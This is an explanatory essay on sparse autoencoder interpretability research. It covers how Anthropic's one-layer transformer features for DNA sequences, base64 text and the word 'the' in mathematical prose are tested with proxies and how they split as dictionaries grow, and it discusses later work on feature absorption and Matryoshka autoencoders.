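$$\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{DNA})}{P(s)}=\ln\frac{(1/4)^{n}}{\prod_{t\in s}p(t)}$$

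Here $n$ is the number of characters in the string and $p(t)$ is the frequency of token $t$. Suppose that AGT and GCC are single tokens and that each makes up one token in a million. (This frequency and the others below are assumptions.) The six letters of AGTGCC have a probability of $(1/4)^6$, or about 0.00024, as random DNA and $10^{-12}$ as two random tokens. The ratio is about 240 million, and its natural logarithm is about 19.

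As with the Arabic proxy, each token gets the highest score among the strings that end with it, so each further triplet in a long DNA sequence raises the score by about 9.7. *Towards Monosemanticity* uses a logarithm because features act almost linearly on the logits, so training should make them track log-likelihoods.

The proxy can give a clearly positive score to a token that isn't DNA, such as CAT when it is the English word. If CAT makes up one token in 100,000 of the training text, its ratio is $\tfrac{1}{64}\div10^{-5}\approx1{,}560$, with a logarithm of about 7. A positive score means only that a string is more common in DNA than in the training text as a whole, which can be true even if the string usually appears outside DNA.

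Suppose that AGT occurs only in DNA and that the tokenizer cuts DNA into triplets, so that one in 64 DNA tokens is AGT. At the assumed frequencies, a million tokens of training text contain one AGT and ten CATs. DNA must then account for 64 of those million tokens, and one of the 64 is CAT. The other nine CATs are not DNA, despite CAT's score of 7. Bricken and colleagues avoid this problem by always scoring at least two tokens together.

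The score of 19 for AGTGCC is too high, for a different reason. If DNA makes up 64 tokens in a million, no string can be more than about 15,600 times as common in DNA as in the whole text, and the natural logarithm of 15,600 is 9.7. The proxy exceeds this limit because it treats AGT and GCC as independent. In real text, the token after AGT is very likely to be DNA too, so the pair's frequency is much higher than the proxy's estimate of $10^{-12}$.

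This error does little harm because the team uses only the sign of the score. The scores fall into two separate groups, so moving the threshold slightly would change few classifications. With the threshold at zero, the proxy is close to a simple test of whether the last two tokens contain only the letters A, T, C and G. A three-letter token made of these letters lowers the score only if it accounts for more than one in 64 of all tokens, and no such token is nearly that common. Text that isn't DNA can also pass this test, such as the film title *GATTACA* in capitals, if the tokenizer splits it into two or more tokens.

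### Where the proxy and the feature disagree

The thresholded proxy has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with the activations of A/1/2937. All ten random examples with an activation above 6.0 were DNA sequences. At lower activations, the feature was often active on tokens where the proxy was off. Bricken and colleagues looked at random examples from four levels of activation, including zero, both where the proxy was on and where it was off. The text was DNA in all but two of the cases where the feature and the proxy disagreed.

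Many of the rejected sequences contain a character outside the four letters, such as a space, a punctuation mark or a symbol for a missing base. One example is TGG AGT. Biologists often write genes in spaced triplets because three bases encode one amino acid, the building block of a protein. The effect on the score is drastic. For base64, the team gives any character outside the expected set a probability of $10^{-10}$, and it presumably did the same for DNA. If the tokenizer attaches each space to the triplet after it, and the spaced triplet is also one token in a million, the triplet contributes

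$$\ln\frac{10^{-10}\times(1/4)^3}{10^{-6}}\approx-13.4$$

Two triplets score about −27 with spaces and 19 without. Adding more of the spaced sequence lowers the score further, so the proxy stays off for the entire gene.

The feature also fires on the characters `'-` in the string `5'-TCT`. A strand of DNA has two chemically different ends, called 5′ and 3′, and biologists mark the end at which a written sequence begins, so DNA letters should follow the mark. When the team set the feature to zero, the transformer became worse at predicting those letters. The proxy counts this activation as an error because it scores only the text up to the current token, and the mark itself is not DNA. The feature is useful to the transformer because it helps predict the next token.

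The sample also included the opposite disagreement, with the proxy on and the feature off. This text was DNA too, and the feature began to fire on the next token. A/1/2937 may miss the first few tokens of a sequence. A plausible reason is that the transformer doesn't yet have enough evidence, as the CAT example suggests. The proxy has a similar gap, because at the first token of a sequence it must include a token from the preceding text. After a mark such as `5'-`, the feature can be active before the sequence begins.

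### One feature for the whole context

A/1 has several features for Arabic script but only one for DNA, A/1/2937. That feature does not fire on the opening tokens of a DNA sequence, and no other feature in the dictionary covers them.

By the end of a long sequence, A/1/2937 is the only feature still active, so the reconstruction of all 512 neurons is $\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}_d+f\,\mathbf{d}$, where $f$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction. The dictionary can then distinguish a sequence that has just reached AGT from one that has just reached GCC only by the value of $f$. This may lose little information, because DNA probably looks almost random to a small transformer, and the most useful prediction is then that more of the same letters will follow. The feature's logit weights are consistent with this, since the tokens with the highest weights are all combinations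 of bases such as AGT and GCC.

No single neuron matches the DNA feature. A/neurons/67 has the activations that correlate best with the feature's, but DNA makes up only a tiny part of the text that activates it. A different neuron, A/neurons/227, has the largest coefficient in the feature's direction, but its strongest examples include no DNA sequences. If the autoencoder had merely copied a neuron, both searches should have led to that neuron.

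### What a correlation of 0.8 can establish

A correlation this high did not arise by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that correlating features with labels is risky when researchers test thousands of features, because some will match by luck. The warning matters for small samples and weak correlations. Over 40 million tokens, the number the team used for Arabic, an unrelated feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.0002 with the proxy, and even the best of 4,096 unrelated features would fall far below 0.8.

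The harder problem is to explain why the correlation is not higher. Part of the shortfall may have nothing to do with errors, because the proxy is either on or off while the feature varies in strength. Suppose the two were active on exactly the same tokens. For a rare kind of text, their correlation would be close to

$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}}$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation on those tokens and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the activations were spread evenly between zero and the maximum, $r$ would be about 0.87. A correlation of 0.8 could therefore come from a feature and a proxy that agree on nearly every token.

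It could also come from serious errors, and the number does not reveal whose errors they are. The earlier formula for on-and-off features, the square root of specificity times sensitivity, treats the two kinds of error alike. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) proves it as the limit for rare events. (Precision is another word for specificity as defined here, and recall for sensitivity.) The formula equals the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the square root of the product of their separate totals. Four quite different situations then give the same result in a large sample with 1,000 tokens of DNA:

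| Situation | Feature on | Proxy on | Both on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy misses some DNA | 1,000 | 640 | 640 | 0.8 |
| The feature misses some DNA | 640 | 1,000 | 640 | 0.8 |
| Each misses a fifth of the DNA, independently | 800 | 800 | 640 | 0.8 |
| The feature also fires on unrelated text | 1,563 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 |

In the last situation, 36 per cent of the feature's active tokens have nothing to do with DNA, so it is polysemantic. The correlation alone can't rule this out. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports precision and recall separately, which keeps the two kinds of error distinct. In one of its examples, a feature's explanation is a simple text pattern with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The on-and-off formula would combine these into 0.74, hiding that the precision is nearly perfect and the recall mediocre.

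The examples are evidence against the polysemantic reading of A/1/2937. Nearly all the disagreements that the team read were DNA that the proxy had missed, which points to the situation in the table's top row. This evidence is limited because the samples are small. If a quarter of the feature's strong activations were on other text, ten random examples would still all be DNA about 6 per cent of the time. The examples also came from chosen activation levels, so the share of disagreements that were DNA is not an error rate for the whole feature.

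The feature matches its counterpart in transformer B (correlation 0.92) more closely than it matches the proxy. This suggests that the two features share something the proxy lacks, which could be spaced sequences, variation in strength or a mistake.

A proxy can also be too broad, as the one for base64 was. A good correlation does not show that researchers have described a feature at the right level of generality, because a feature for DNA letters and a feature for all biological sequences could both correlate well with the same proxy. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, gives two machine-written labels for one feature of Gemma 2 27B, a larger model from Google. One label is about DNA sequences and molecular biology, and the other is about combinations of letters like ATCG. To choose between such descriptions, researchers would need to test the feature on text where the descriptions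 predict different results, such as protein sequences or prose about genes.

Later researchers have looked for ways to test features without writing a proxy. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activate a feature, used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. They left written descriptions of the feature out of the prompt because including them had made the new passages less likely to activate it. Some descriptions appeared to be too general.

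Researchers tested a dictionary of about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. The passages did not seem to be the cause, since human judges rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples.

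If the 15 examples for A/1/2937 included spaced triplets, the new passages probably would too, and nobody would have to add spaces to a formula. However, the method tests only sensitivity, so a feature that fired on both DNA and recipes would pass, because the language model could write more of each.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes the uncertainty about the proxy by using artificial data. Its standard version builds vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features and compares each unit of a sparse autoencoder with the true feature it matches best, so every disagreement is the autoencoder's error. No list of true features exists for a real transformer, so researchers who find a disagreement have to read the text to see whether the proxy or the autoencoder is wrong.

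## The base64 features: one in a small dictionary, three in a larger one

The 4,096-feature dictionary A/1 has one feature for DNA but three for base64. Bricken and colleagues at first suspected a fault, because all three seemed to cover the same kind of text. When they looked more closely at where each one fires, they unexpectedly found a quirk of the tokenizer and a difference between kinds of encoded data.

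Base64 represents binary data, such as an image attached to an email, as text. An encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and becomes one character: A to Z for 0 to 25, a to z for 26 to 51, the digits 0 to 9 for 52 to 61, and + and / for 62 and 63. The output usually looks like a random mixture of letters and digits. Josh Batson, a co-author of the paper who posts online as thebasepoint (2023), gives the example `dQw4w9WgXcQ`, from the web address of a video.

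### How three features cover the same text

In the 512-feature dictionary, A/0/45 appears to fire on every token of a base64 string. When it is active, the transformer is more likely to write short, random-looking tokens such as `zc`, `Ct` and `ZY`. In A/1, three narrower features together seem to cover the same tokens:

| Feature | Features in its dictionary | Where it fires |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/45 | 512 | All tokens of base64 strings |
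| A/1/2357 | 4,096 | Base64, mainly on letters |
| A/1/2364 | 4,096 | Base64, mainly on single digits |
| A/1/1544 | 4,096 | Base64 that decodes to readable text |

The three base64 features can overlap. A letter in a string that decodes to readable text could activate both A/1/2357 and A/1/1544, because being a letter depends only on the token, while decoding to readable text depends on the whole string. thebasepoint describes A/1/2357 as firing on all base64 except single digits, which suggests that this happens.

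### Why single digits have their own feature

The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together, and pairs of digits are common enough to have their own tokens. The tokenizer would never split `Bq89mp` into `Bq`, `8`, `9` and `mp`, because it would merge the two digits into `89`. So a single-digit token can't come right after another single-digit token, even in a random base64 string, where earlier characters don't help predict later ones.

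A rough calculation shows how much the transformer can gain from this. Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so a model that ignored the tokenizer would give digits about 16 per cent of the probability for the next character. After a single digit, that 16 per cent is wasted. Redistributing it among the other 54 characters multiplies their probabilities by $64/54\approx1.19$ and lowers the loss on that token by $\ln(64/54)\approx0.17$. In random base64, about one character in nine is a digit with no digit on either side, so the transformer often has a chance to make this gain. (The calculation treats every letter as a token of its own, whereas many real tokens contain several.)

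The logit weights of A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 promote largely the same tokens, but A/1/2364, which fires on digits, has much lower weights for digits. According to thebasepoint, the two sets of weights are highly correlated except for ten tokens, presumably the digits 0 to 9. That would fit the tokenizer's rule well, because the rule strictly excludes only a single-digit token after another single-digit token. The string `789` could still become `7` and `89` if the tokenizer merged the last two digits first and had no token for all three.

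The transformer doesn't need its neurons to apply this rule. The rule depends only on the current token and holds in every kind of text, so the path that carries the token's vector past the MLP layer to the unembedding could lower the scores of digits by itself. The difference in logit weights shows that the MLP layer contributes too. A plausible reason is that a general base64 signal would raise the scores of digits along with everything else, which would work against the rule whenever the current token is a single digit.

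### Decoding the third feature

A/1/1544 was harder to explain because it fired on some base64 strings and not others for no obvious reason. Brian Chen, another of the paper's authors, noticed that it responded strongly to `ICAg`, which encodes only spaces. The paper gives the clue as `ICAgICAg`, a longer token that also encodes only spaces.

A space is the number 32 in ASCII, the standard code for basic English characters, and its eight bits are 00100000. The encoder joins the bits of three spaces and cuts them again after every sixth bit:

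$$\underbrace{00100000}_{\text{space}}\;\underbrace{00100000}_{\text{space}}\;\underbrace{00100000}_{\text{space}}$$

$$\underbrace{001000}_{8\,\to\,\text{I}}\;\underbrace{000010}_{2\,\to\,\text{C}}\;\underbrace{000000}_{0\,\to\,\text{A}}\;\underbrace{100000}_{32\,\to\,\text{g}}$$

Three spaces therefore become `ICAg`, and six become `ICAgICAg`. Long runs of spaces are typical of code, where programmers use them to indent lines.

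Chen then ran the feature's other examples through a base64 decoder. By thebasepoint's account, every one decoded cleanly into plain text, usually code. Bricken and colleagues did the same check for all three features. The top examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decode to ASCII, but none of the top examples for A/1/2357 or A/1/2364 did.

Decoding has to start at the right character because each group of four characters encodes three bytes. If it starts one character late, the repeating string `ICAgICAg` is read in groups of `CAgI`, whose characters have the values 2, 0, 32 and 8. Their bits form three bytes with the value 8, the control code for a backspace. An example that starts in the middle of a longer string may therefore decode to nonsense, so the team picked the stretch of each example that gave the most printable characters.

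That procedure could produce readable text by luck, but only in short pieces. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so four random base64 characters decode to three printable ones about 5 per cent of the time. For 16 random characters, which decode to 12 bytes, the chance that all are printable is about 7 in a million. Long stretches of readable code are therefore strong evidence against luck. The search found none in the other features' top examples, which suggests that it did not create the pattern.

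The transformer can benefit from telling the two kinds of base64 apart. Every ASCII byte begins with a 0 bit, so the first character of each group has a value below 32 and must be a capital letter or one of a to f. If the group begins with a lowercase letter of the original text, the first character must be one of seven: Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e. Compressed or encrypted data has no such pattern. The transformer can use this difference without decoding anything, because some combinations of characters are far more common than others in encoded text, and a one-layer transformer can learn which ones tend to occur together.

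### Testing A/1/2357

Of the three features, the paper tests A/1/2357 most thoroughly. Random examples from each level of activation suggest that it is quite specific to base64. Yet its correlation with the base64 proxy is 0.38, far below the correlations of the Arabic and DNA features with their own proxies (0.74 and 0.8).

Bricken and colleagues mostly blame the proxy for being too broad. It works like the DNA proxy, with a probability of 1/64 for each base64 character. Hexadecimal, another way of writing binary data, uses only the digits and the letters A to F, all of which are base64 characters. Hexadecimal strings are also rare in ordinary text, so the proxy gives them a high score. The dictionary has a separate feature for these strings, A/1/3817, so A/1/2357 correctly stays inactive on them.

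The formula can also give a positive score to text that isn't base64. The proxy's model of base64 assigns a two-character token a probability of $(1/64)^2$, or 1 in 4,096, so any such token that is rarer than this in the training text scores above zero, even if it is a fragment of an unusual surname.

If the proxy and the feature were simply on or off, and A/1/2357 fired only on tokens that the proxy accepts, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that it fired on about 14 per cent of them ($0.38^2$). The missing digits can't explain much of this gap. If single digits made up a ninth of base64 tokens and were all that the feature missed, the correlation would still be about 0.94. An overly broad proxy is a more likely cause, although variation in the feature's strength would also lower the correlation. Erratic firing does not seem to be the cause, because the feature's correlation with the closest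 feature in transformer B is 0.85.

The logit weights of A/1/2357 have a second peak of tokens that are highly specific to base64, just as the Arabic feature's weights have one for Arabic. But the change from ordinary tokens to base64 tokens is more gradual. An Arabic letter is nearly always a sign of Arabic script, whereas `fr` can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French. Suppose that `fr` and `zf` are equally common in base64 but that `fr` is 50 times as common in other text. The transformer would tend to start with a score for `fr` that is about 3.9 higher ($\ln 50$), so the feature would have to add about 3.9 less to `fr` to bring both tokens to the same probability. Letter combinations differ widely in how common they are outside base64, so the weights spread over a range.

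Bricken reports in his thesis that activating the base64 feature makes the transformer generate base64 text. Part of the effect may come from the generated text itself, since each base64 token the transformer writes also tends to activate the feature on the next step. Keeping A/1/2364 active instead would be a useful comparison. Judging by its logit weights, the transformer would generate similar text but with very few single digits, because the feature would lower their scores at every step.

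The neuron that correlates best with A/1/2357 is A/neurons/470, but the correlation is only 0.18, so it accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the feature's activity. This neuron responds noticeably to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. It raises the scores of base64 tokens somewhat, and those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. The team had earlier found a base64 neuron, but in a different kind of one-layer model.

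### Did the division come from the transformer or the dictionary?

The number of base64 features depends on the size of the dictionary, rising from one in A/0 to three in A/1. Bricken and colleagues report "many more" in A/2, which has 16,384 features. Nothing suggests that the transformer has exactly three units for base64.

A small dictionary may have only one base64 feature because splitting it would help on too few tokens. If base64 made up one token in a thousand, single digits in base64 would make up roughly one in 9,000, and a separate feature for them could improve the reconstruction only on those tokens. With 512 features, training can lower the loss more by using them for more common text, while a dictionary of 4,096 has room for rarer distinctions.

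Dictionary size does not determine how the features divide, however. The autoencoder separated single digits from letters, a difference that matters for predicting the next token, even though its training did not involve the logits. It could have separated capitals from lowercase letters, or long tokens from short ones. The logit weights of A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 differ where the tokenizer's rule implies they should, so the transformer must treat the two situations differently.

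The transformer could still represent "base64" and "single digit" independently and add them, rather than have a separate unit for digits in base64. The L1 penalty would then favour one feature for the combination, as it may have favoured a special feature for the Arabic prefix "al-". That feature would have the same logit weights, because these depend linearly on the feature's direction. Its base64 component would promote base64 tokens, and its digit component would suppress digits.

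The directions of the features do not settle the matter either. All three base64 features have similar directions in the decoder, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to the similar predictions the features make. A shared base64 component would also explain the similarity. One could test this second explanation by subtracting the direction of A/1/2357 from that of A/1/2364 and comparing the difference with what single digits contribute in other text, such as page numbers. If the transformer simply adds two signals, the difference should match that contribution.

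Changing the dictionary's size may not help decide between these accounts. *A is for Absorption* found that varying size and sparsity was not enough to close the gaps in apparently monosemantic features. It attributes the gaps to the pressure for sparsity acting on features that occur together, as base64 and a single digit do whenever a base64 string contains that digit.

A/1/1544 is harder to explain as a sum of two independent signals. Single digits occur in all sorts of text, but a string can hardly decode to readable text unless it is encoded, so the feature seems to mark a distinction within base64. How much the transformer uses it is less certain, because the detailed comparison of logit weights covers only the features for letters and digits.

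In a control experiment, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. Besides single-token features, this autoencoder had some that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the team could not interpret them. This result favours the trained transformer, but A/1/1544 also looked arbitrary until Chen tried a decoder, so a feature that nobody can explain may still follow an untested rule.

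"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return broader versions of them. On this view, A/0/45 summarizes the three base64 features in A/1, which themselves summarize still finer features. The paper also allows that there may be no correct number of features. In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers wrote in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they still had no clear evidence that they had found the true features. They left open whether features are more than a useful abstraction.

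*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which combines features from several sparse autoencoders into one, reports that larger autoencoders learn entirely new features as well as features similar to those in smaller ones. The three base64 features in A/1 seem to replace A/0/45 rather than add to it, so a combined dictionary containing all four would represent much of the same signal twice.

Splitting features into more specific ones is not always better. The forum post *do sparse autoencoders find true features* considers the extreme case, where features are so narrow that they lose all the structure in the data. For base64, a feature for every possible string of eight characters would require $64^8$ features, or about 281 trillion, and none of them would show what the strings have in common. The post still argues that splitting too much is probably less harmful than splitting too little, because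 researchers can trace how a model works even from pieces that are smaller than necessary. For only detecting base64, A/0/45 is the better choice, since a detector built on A/1/2357 alone would miss the digits.

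## The word "the" in mathematical text, and how features split as the dictionary grows

The three base64 features are an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. The most detailed example in *Towards Monosemanticity* involves the word "the" in mathematical prose. In the 512-feature dictionary, A/0/341 fires on this use of "the" and raises the scores of words that often follow it, such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem".

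A/0/341 also fires, less strongly, on words such as "this" and "special", which, like "the", tend to come before the rest of a noun phrase. This fits a feature that predicts how a mathematical noun phrase continues, though these activations would be errors in a feature that only detected "the". The same interpretation explains why A/0/341 promotes the adjective "latter". Bricken and colleagues therefore suggest interpreting each feature in a one-layer model by its effect on the output as well as by its input.

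### From mathematics to its branches

A/2, with 16,384 features, has separate features for "the" in different fields:

| Feature | Kind of text | Words it promotes after "the" |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/341 | Mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| A/2/15021 | Machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| A/2/4878 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| A/2/2609 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

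The larger dictionaries also separate "the" from "a", since slightly different nouns follow the two words. In A/4, which is larger still, more than a hundred features respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. The team had not expected to find so many features for a word in a particular context. Small dictionaries often have one feature for the word and another for the context, and larger ones replace them with features for the word in that context.

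To trace these families, the team needed a way to link features across dictionaries. They compared activations with a masked cosine similarity. Let $f_t$ and $g_t$ be the activations of two features on token $t$. The first step uses only the tokens on which $f$ is active:

$$\frac{\sum_{t:\,f_t>0} f_t\,g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,f_t>0} f_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t:\,f_t>0} g_t^2}}$$

The second step is to repeat the calculation on the tokens where $g$ is active. The team took the larger of the two values and drew a link wherever it exceeded about 0.4.

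The masking keeps a narrow feature linked to a broad one even when the broad one also fires on many other tokens. Suppose a broad feature has an activation of 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a narrow feature has an activation of 1 only on 50 of those tokens. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $\sqrt{50/1000}\approx0.22$, which would fall below the threshold. Computed over just the narrow feature's 50 tokens, the similarity is 1.

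The threshold is lenient. For features that are either on or off, the measure is the square root of the share of the rarer feature's tokens on which the other also fires, so 0.4 corresponds to a share of only 16 per cent. Bricken and colleagues chose it to keep the graph small enough to draw but still show how richly the features split.

The graph for technical text starts from three A/0 features. Features merge as well as split, so the graph is not a tree, and a narrow feature can descend from more than one broader feature. The lenient threshold may account for some of the merging, because up to six broad features could each cover more than 16 per cent of a narrow feature's tokens without overlapping. Some merging would occur even under a stricter threshold, because a feature for "the" in machine learning overlaps both with any feature for "the" in technical prose and with any feature for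 machine learning in general.

### Features that fire on a single token

Small dictionaries contain many features that fire strongly on every occurrence of one token and only on that token. One of them fires on " P", the token that begins a word like "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits off the first letter. Such a feature seems to be a poor use of the MLP layer, because the path that bypasses the layer can already store which tokens usually follow " P".

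Bricken and colleagues think that the transformer has many features for " P", each for a different context, and that a small dictionary cannot separate them. Larger dictionaries contain a range of " P" features with different effects on the next token. The team found this family by reading examples, because the similarity measure did not link its features, so the evidence for it is less systematic than for "the".

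*Tokenized SAEs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct remedy, adding a lookup table with one entry per token to the autoencoder. The features then no longer have to reconstruct what a token contributes in every context. With the table, single-token features became much less frequent. This result fits the idea of an unsplit group, since the table can supply the group's average. But the table would also work if the activations contained a fixed component for each token, so the result does not show that the transformer has many " P" features.

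### Why a small dictionary can merge features

The conjecture that dictionaries of different sizes show one ideal set of features at different resolutions requires some of those features to point in similar directions, so that a small dictionary can replace several with one. For example, two features that are never active together, with directions of length 1, could be replaced by a single direction halfway between them. The replacement misses half of the squared length of each original if the two are at right angles, but only 5 per cent if their cosine similarity is 0.9.

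The ideal features would therefore have to lie in tight clusters. In the group's earlier toy models, features instead spread out evenly, which limited interference. Bricken and colleagues now attribute clustering mainly to features having similar effects on the output. Nearly every feature that fires on a full stop should promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter, whatever the text is about. To produce the same predictions, these features need similar neuron activations, and so similar directions. Features that often fire together may also end up close to one another.

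On this view, the exact number of features matters less than it might seem, and a small dictionary gives a useful summary of a large model. There may be no correct number, possibly because some features form a continuous surface rather than separate directions. A dictionary could cover such a surface with ever more features, which would explain why splitting continues. There is some evidence for this in larger models. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom point to earlier work in which features for the days of the week form a circle, and doubt that the separate features represent the circle well.

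### Does the transformer need a feature for "the" in physics?

A scheme with fewer features would have one for "the" and one for physics, and both would be active at once in a physics paper. Researchers call this a compositional code, whereas a local code has a separate feature for each combination. With 100 words and 100 subjects, a compositional code needs 200 features and a local code needs 10,000. Bricken and colleagues offer two explanations for the local code in their dictionaries.

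The first explanation is that the transformer uses a compositional code and the L1 penalty hides it. As with the Arabic prefix "al-", one combined feature incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning combinations when it has spare features. Splitting would then increase with dictionary size even if the transformer had no units for those combinations. Clarke and colleagues also think sparse autoencoders are biased towards local codes, and add that training might favour a compositional code in the language model itself, since such a code could be more flexible.

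The second explanation is that the transformer really does use a local code, at least in part, because it allows sharper predictions. Suppose that "the" and "physics" are separate features and that each adds 2 to the logit of "Lagrangian". A joint feature could add 4 when both are present and nothing otherwise:

| Current token and text | Two separate features | One joint feature |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in a physics paper | +4 | +4 |
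| "the" in a recipe | +2 | 0 |
| Another word in a physics paper | +2 | 0 |
| Another word in a recipe | 0 | 0 |

In the physics paper, both schemes multiply the odds of "Lagrangian" by about 55 ($e^4$). In the recipe, the separate feature for "the" still multiplies them by about 7.4 ($e^2$), while the joint feature doesn't change them. No choice of weights can make the separate features match the joint feature. When the effects of word and subject add, the first and last rows of the table must have the same total as the two middle rows, and in the joint feature's column these totals differ.

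If a feature for "the" adds 2 to the logit of every noun, it raises "Lagrangian" even in a recipe, but it raises "oven" by the same amount, so the softmax leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Separate features for "the" and for the topic fail only where the correct prediction differs from the sum of their effects, as with a physics noun that is common after "the" but rare after "a". The team found such differences but described them as slight.

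The features' location in the MLP layer also supports the second explanation. Effects that add up do not require an MLP layer, since the attention block and the bypass can contribute to the logits directly, but an MLP layer can respond to combinations. For example, if $a$ is 1 on the word "the" and $b$ is 1 in physics text, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is active only when both are present. Bricken and colleagues therefore find it natural for an MLP layer to produce many features for such combinations, and they expect the second explanation to be at least partly right.

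As with the base64 features, the promoted words do not show whether the transformer is adding two independent signals, because a feature for their sum would promote the same words. A better test would record the activations of the 512 neurons on "the" and on some other word, in both physics papers and recipes. If the transformer adds independent signals, moving from recipes to physics should change the activations in about the same way for both words.

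### How a general feature develops gaps

Splitting does little harm if the narrow features jointly cover what the broad one did. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, *A is for Absorption* describes one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a small l, so using both features covers both cases. Absorption is worse because the general feature remains and appears to work, but fails on particular cases.

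The paper reproduces absorption with artificial data. It places four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trains a four-feature autoencoder on their sums. When the original features fire independently, the autoencoder recovers all four perfectly. The paper then lets the second feature fire only when the first is also active, just as "short" occurs only with "begins with S". The autoencoder's version of the first feature then stops firing whenever the second is present, and its direction for the second feature comes to contain both original directions.

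They then checked that the same thing happens in Gemma. The feature for "short" points only about a fifth as much in the "begins with S" direction as the main feature for S does, but it fires about five times as strongly on the word "short", so the two features contribute similar amounts. When they removed the S component from the direction for "short", ablating that feature no longer significantly affected how the model identified the first letter, which shows that the information about the letter had moved into the narrower feature.

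Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds from other researchers, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This complicates the idea that a larger dictionary shows the same features at a higher resolution. A large dictionary could still have a general feature for "the" that fails to activate in machine learning papers because a narrower feature activates there instead. The sparsity penalty would cause this gap even if the transformer treated "the" the same way everywhere.

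### Training small and large dictionaries together

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent these gaps by changing the training. Their autoencoder is named after Russian nesting dolls. Its first few features have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a longer list that includes them has to do so, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

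$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\left\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of list lengths, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. (A further term deals with dead features.)

A two-feature example shows why training no longer favors absorption. Let the input be $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, where the general part $\mathbf{g}$ and the specific part $\mathbf{s}$ are unit vectors at right angles. The loss includes the squared error from reconstructing the input with the first feature alone and again with both features. If the first feature represents $\mathbf{g}$ and stays on, its error alone is 1. If it switches off and the second feature represents the whole input, that error is 2. In both cases, the two features together reconstruct the input exactly. Absorption would replace two activations of 1 with one of $\sqrt2$, reducing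 their sum by about 0.59, so under an L1 penalty it would lower the total loss only if the penalty constant were above about 1.7.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this autoencoder's general features stayed active in cases where an ordinary autoencoder's wrongly did not. Bussmann and colleagues also found such a gap in ordinary dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the nested training reduced absorption and made the features' directions less alike, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

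*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites SAEBench tests in which Matryoshka autoencoders showed substantially less absorption, less splitting and fewer features for combinations than other designs, but adds that some of these problems remain.

Nested training is still a poor test of whether the transformer has a general feature for "the". The short lists must cover a great deal of text with few features, so training tends to produce general features whether or not the transformer has them. If the transformer had a hundred separate "the" features with similar directions, the best single substitute would be close to their average and would look like a general feature.

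### Do larger dictionaries approach a final set?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) directly tested the conjecture of ideal features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

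Small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher when this feature was active than when it was inactive, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had largely left the phrase out, rather than blurring it into a broader feature. By analogy, A/0 may summarise mathematical prose well but miss other kinds of text entirely.

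Large dictionaries had the opposite fault, because many of their features looked like combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, so each input activates only one, which is sparser but captures nothing new about the inputs. Some features in their larger dictionaries resembled several features of a smaller one, much as the "the" features merged across A/0 and A/2.

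To break such features into parts, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each direction as a sum of about four parts drawn from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

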